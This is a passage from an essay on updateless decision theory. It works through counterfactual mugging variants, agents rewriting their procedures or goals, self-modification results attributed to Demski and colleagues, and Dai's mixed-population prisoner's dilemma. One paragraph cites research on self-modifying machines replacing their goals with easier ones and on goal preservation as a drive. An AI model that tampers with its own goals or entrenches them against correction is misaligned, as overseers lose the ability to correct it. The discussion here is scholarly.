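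Demski also describes a mugging that never ends. Every week Omega asks for another $100 over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid. Judged by the prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first. By the hundredth week the agent has handed over $10,000, and Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then. He considers a rule that an agent should eventually update on every fact, however slowly, which would make it stop paying at some point, but he doesn't endorse the rule as a requirement of rationality. An agent that follows it might have come to distrust its original prior, or it might have come to care less about the heads world, and we couldn't tell which from the payments alone.

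The late committer can commit to acting on the beliefs it had at the time, or on the beliefs it should have had. Likewise, the loyal agent can honour what its past self wanted, or what that self would have wanted if better informed, as people sometimes do with a friend's wishes. So all four descriptions have versions with an open-minded agent and versions without one. The descriptions still differ in what counts as a mistake, since someone can be wrong about the chance of meeting lizards without being wrong to care about them.

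### A payment that never goes through

In the ordinary coin case, suppose the coin has landed tails and the agent is reaching for its wallet. A passer-by then grabs the agent by the arm and marches it away, so Omega never gets the $100.

Omega's offer depends on what the agent would do. In Demski and colleagues' statement of the game, for example, Omega considers whether the agent would have given up the money. Omega correctly predicted that the agent would be willing to pay, so the agent still gets the prize on heads. If the agent is certain to be stopped from paying, a policy of being willing to pay is worth ½ × $10,000 = $5,000 under the prior, which is $50 more than usual.

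All four agents tried to pay and none has a reason to try again, so this case doesn't show how their motives differ. The updateless agent has followed the best policy. The carer wanted its heads self to have the prize, and never wanted Omega to have the $100. The late committer has done what it committed itself to do, and the loyal agent's past self would be pleased to have had its chance at the prize for nothing. Only someone who wanted to give the money away for its own sake would try again.

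Changing the rules doesn't help. If Omega gives the prize only when it predicts that the money will actually change hands, and it foresees the passer-by, then it won't give the prize whatever the agent tries to do, so none of the four agents has a reason to try to pay.

The table collects the verdicts.

| Case | Updateless agent | Carer | Late committer | Loyal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction came first | pays | pays | pays if evidential, refuses if causal | pays if loyal to a self from before the prediction |
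| Born into the game | pays | pays | refuses | refuses |
| A digit of pi | pays if its prior left the digit open | refuses, unless it values impossible worlds or possible ones with the opposite bet | pays if it committed itself before learning the digit | pays if its past self did not know the digit |
| A new hypothesis | depends on whether it corrects its prior | depends on whether it revises its weights | depends on whether its commitment allows for corrected beliefs | depends on whether it honours actual or informed wishes |
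| The payment is blocked | tries to pay | tries to pay | tries to pay | tries to pay |

### Rewriting the procedure or the goals

An updating agent that hears of Omega's game before the prediction would want to become one that pays on tails. It could change its procedure so that it chooses policies by its prior, or change its goals so that it cares about its counterfactual selves.

The second change would not work for a causal reasoner, because caring about her heads self doesn't make her pay. She would have to come to want to give Omega money for its own sake, and that desire might lose her money on other occasions.

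An agent that counts logical dependence can use the second method, but it has to give the other world the right weight. Take the earlier coin with a 90 per cent chance of tails and a prize of $800. The best policy there is to refuse, and after tails the translation gives the heads world a weight of one ninth. The table compares two ways of weighting the other world. The first uses one ninth whichever way the coin lands, and the second follows the odds, using one ninth after tails but nine after heads.

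| Concern for the other world | Value of paying, before the toss | Value of paying, after tails |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth, whichever way the coin lands | about $69 | about −$11 |
| One ninth after tails, nine after heads | −$20 | about −$11 |

Before the toss, the agent with the simple concern wants to pay, but after tails it refuses. It still has the problem that led it to change its goals, and would want to change itself again. The other agent prefers to refuse both before the toss and after tails. Its goals survive reflection because it values the two worlds in the ratio of their prior probabilities, whatever it learns. In practice, an agent that wanted to install such goals would have to work out its prior and then keep it.

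An agent's approval of its own goals is not good evidence that it chose them well. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) raises the possibility that a machine able to edit its own code would replace its goals with ones that are easier to achieve. It cites Omohundro's 2008 argument that preserving one's goals is a fundamental drive. A woman who wants money would acquire concern for the version of herself who sees heads only to get more money. Once she has that concern, she judges by it and is content to have lost $100 after tails, but she would also be content if she had replaced her love of money with a love of pebbles.

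### When updateless agents leave themselves alone

If an agent rewrites its procedure instead, it may then choose to rewrite the new procedure in turn. Demski and colleagues prove several results about this possibility. They describe an agent by its policy. Some of the agent's possible acts are self-modifying, meaning that they force it to respond in a certain way to some other observation. For each policy that includes such acts, there is a plain policy with the same outward behaviour, under which the agent only pretends to modify itself and later does what the modification would have made it do.

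Their first result assumes that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. This rules out, for instance, a world that punishes agents for being written in the wrong programming language. Given this assumption, an updateless agent that selects whole policies never strictly prefers one that includes self-modification, because its options already include a policy that behaves the same way without self-modification and does just as well. The agent may still be indifferent between the two.

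The authors find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in a single calculation never has to trust its later self. They turn to the first version of Dai's theory, which chooses a response to one observation at a time. To show that this agent won't want to modify itself, they assume that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each of that policy's acts to be at least as good as its own act. This assumption rules out the coordination failures that led Dai to revise the theory, since an agent prone to them would have a reason to change itself into the later version. But it also comes close to assuming that the agent already makes good choices.

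Their third result replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons:

- Each modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force any further modification.
- Modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as pretending to do so and then responding in the same way.
- The agent expects that a response chosen as part of the best pair of responses will be worth at least as much as that pair, even though it doesn't know which response that is.
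- It is certain that the response it would choose to one observation on its own would also be the best when combined with a good response to another.
- It knows that it will follow its decision rule, though not which acts the rule will select.

The agent never strictly prefers to modify itself under these assumptions either. The third assumption is demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe all three results as mathematical sketches.

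The results don't favour either description of updateless choice, because they depend only on which responses a modification forces, not on whether the agent edited its goals or its procedure. The prior and the utility function also stay fixed, so the theorems don't cover what an agent should do if it comes to think its prior was wrong. In his 2024 post, Demski suspected that an agent with a very broad prior would modify itself out of ignorance. The first theorem holds for any prior, however bad, but only if the agent can compare every policy at once. Demski and colleagues offer conjectures about agents that are still working out what follows from their beliefs.

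Macé and colleagues think that an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only if staying open-minded took more computing power, if it expected open-mindedness to lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if other agents responded better to a closed mind. Other agents might do so because a fixed policy is easier to predict and so makes a more effective commitment. The second of these three reasons concerns the agent's goals, while the other two could apply even if its goals were never in danger.

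### One causal agent among many updateless ones

The usual argument for becoming updateless is that any updating agent would choose to if it could. Dai has described a population in which this isn't true. Most members are updateless agents that take logical dependence into account, and a few are causal agents. They meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma, knowing the makeup of the population but not their partner's type.

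Suppose there are 99 updateless agents and one causal agent, with the payoffs used earlier for the two copies. Each updateless agent cooperates, because its partner is very probably another updateless agent that will reason the same way. The causal agent defects and gets $1,001,000. An updateless agent gets $1,000,000 unless it meets the causal one, so its average is about $989,900. If the causal agent became updateless, it would cooperate and get $1,000,000, which is $1,000 less than it gets now. It would lose the same amount if it came to care about its partners.

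This troubles Dai because it removes a major argument for updateless theory. The causal agent fully understands the situation and has good reason to stay as it is. Dai adds that none of us can be sure we aren't in a similar position.

One reader replied that you always gain when others wrongly think their choices are linked to yours, just as you gain from being able to cheat when nobody else can. Another suggested that the causal agent gains because it can act differently from the majority, and that an updateless agent with slightly different code might do the same. Dai answered that if small differences in code made updateless agents defect against one another, their ability to cooperate would matter little in practice. A third reader thought that updateless agents could always copy the causal agent's behaviour if they cared about doing better than others, but that they decline because they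 care more about how much they get.

Vanessa Kosoy compared the causal agent to a rock in a game of Chicken. Any sensible player swerves to avoid a rock that is rolling straight ahead, so the rock does better than the player, but this doesn't count against the player's decision theory. Dai replied that the causal agent, unlike a rock, is deciding whether to adopt another theory.

As in the dilemma between copies, the players in Dai's case observe nothing before they choose, so refusing to update doesn't affect the result. The case therefore separates agents that take logical dependence into account from agents that don't, and it is consistent with both descriptions of updateless choice.

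Another reply brings updating back in. Suppose all 100 agents count logical dependence, and they wake up in separate rooms, 99 of them blue and one red. The agent in the red room can reason that it is in a different situation from everyone else, so that it can defect without the others doing the same. If it updates on the colour of its room, it defects and gains $1,000. If it is updateless and had an equal chance of waking in any of the rooms, it compares policies by its prior. Defecting only in the red room is worth

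0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $990,010

because it has a 1 per cent chance of being the lone defector and a 98 per cent chance of being in a blue room with a partner from another blue room. Cooperating in every room is worth $1,000,000, so it cooperates even when it sees red walls. An updating agent would cooperate there too if it cared a little about its partner. But this would be ordinary concern for another person who really exists, and it would still lead the agent to cooperate if it had known from the start that it would be the one in the red room. The updateless agent would then defect.
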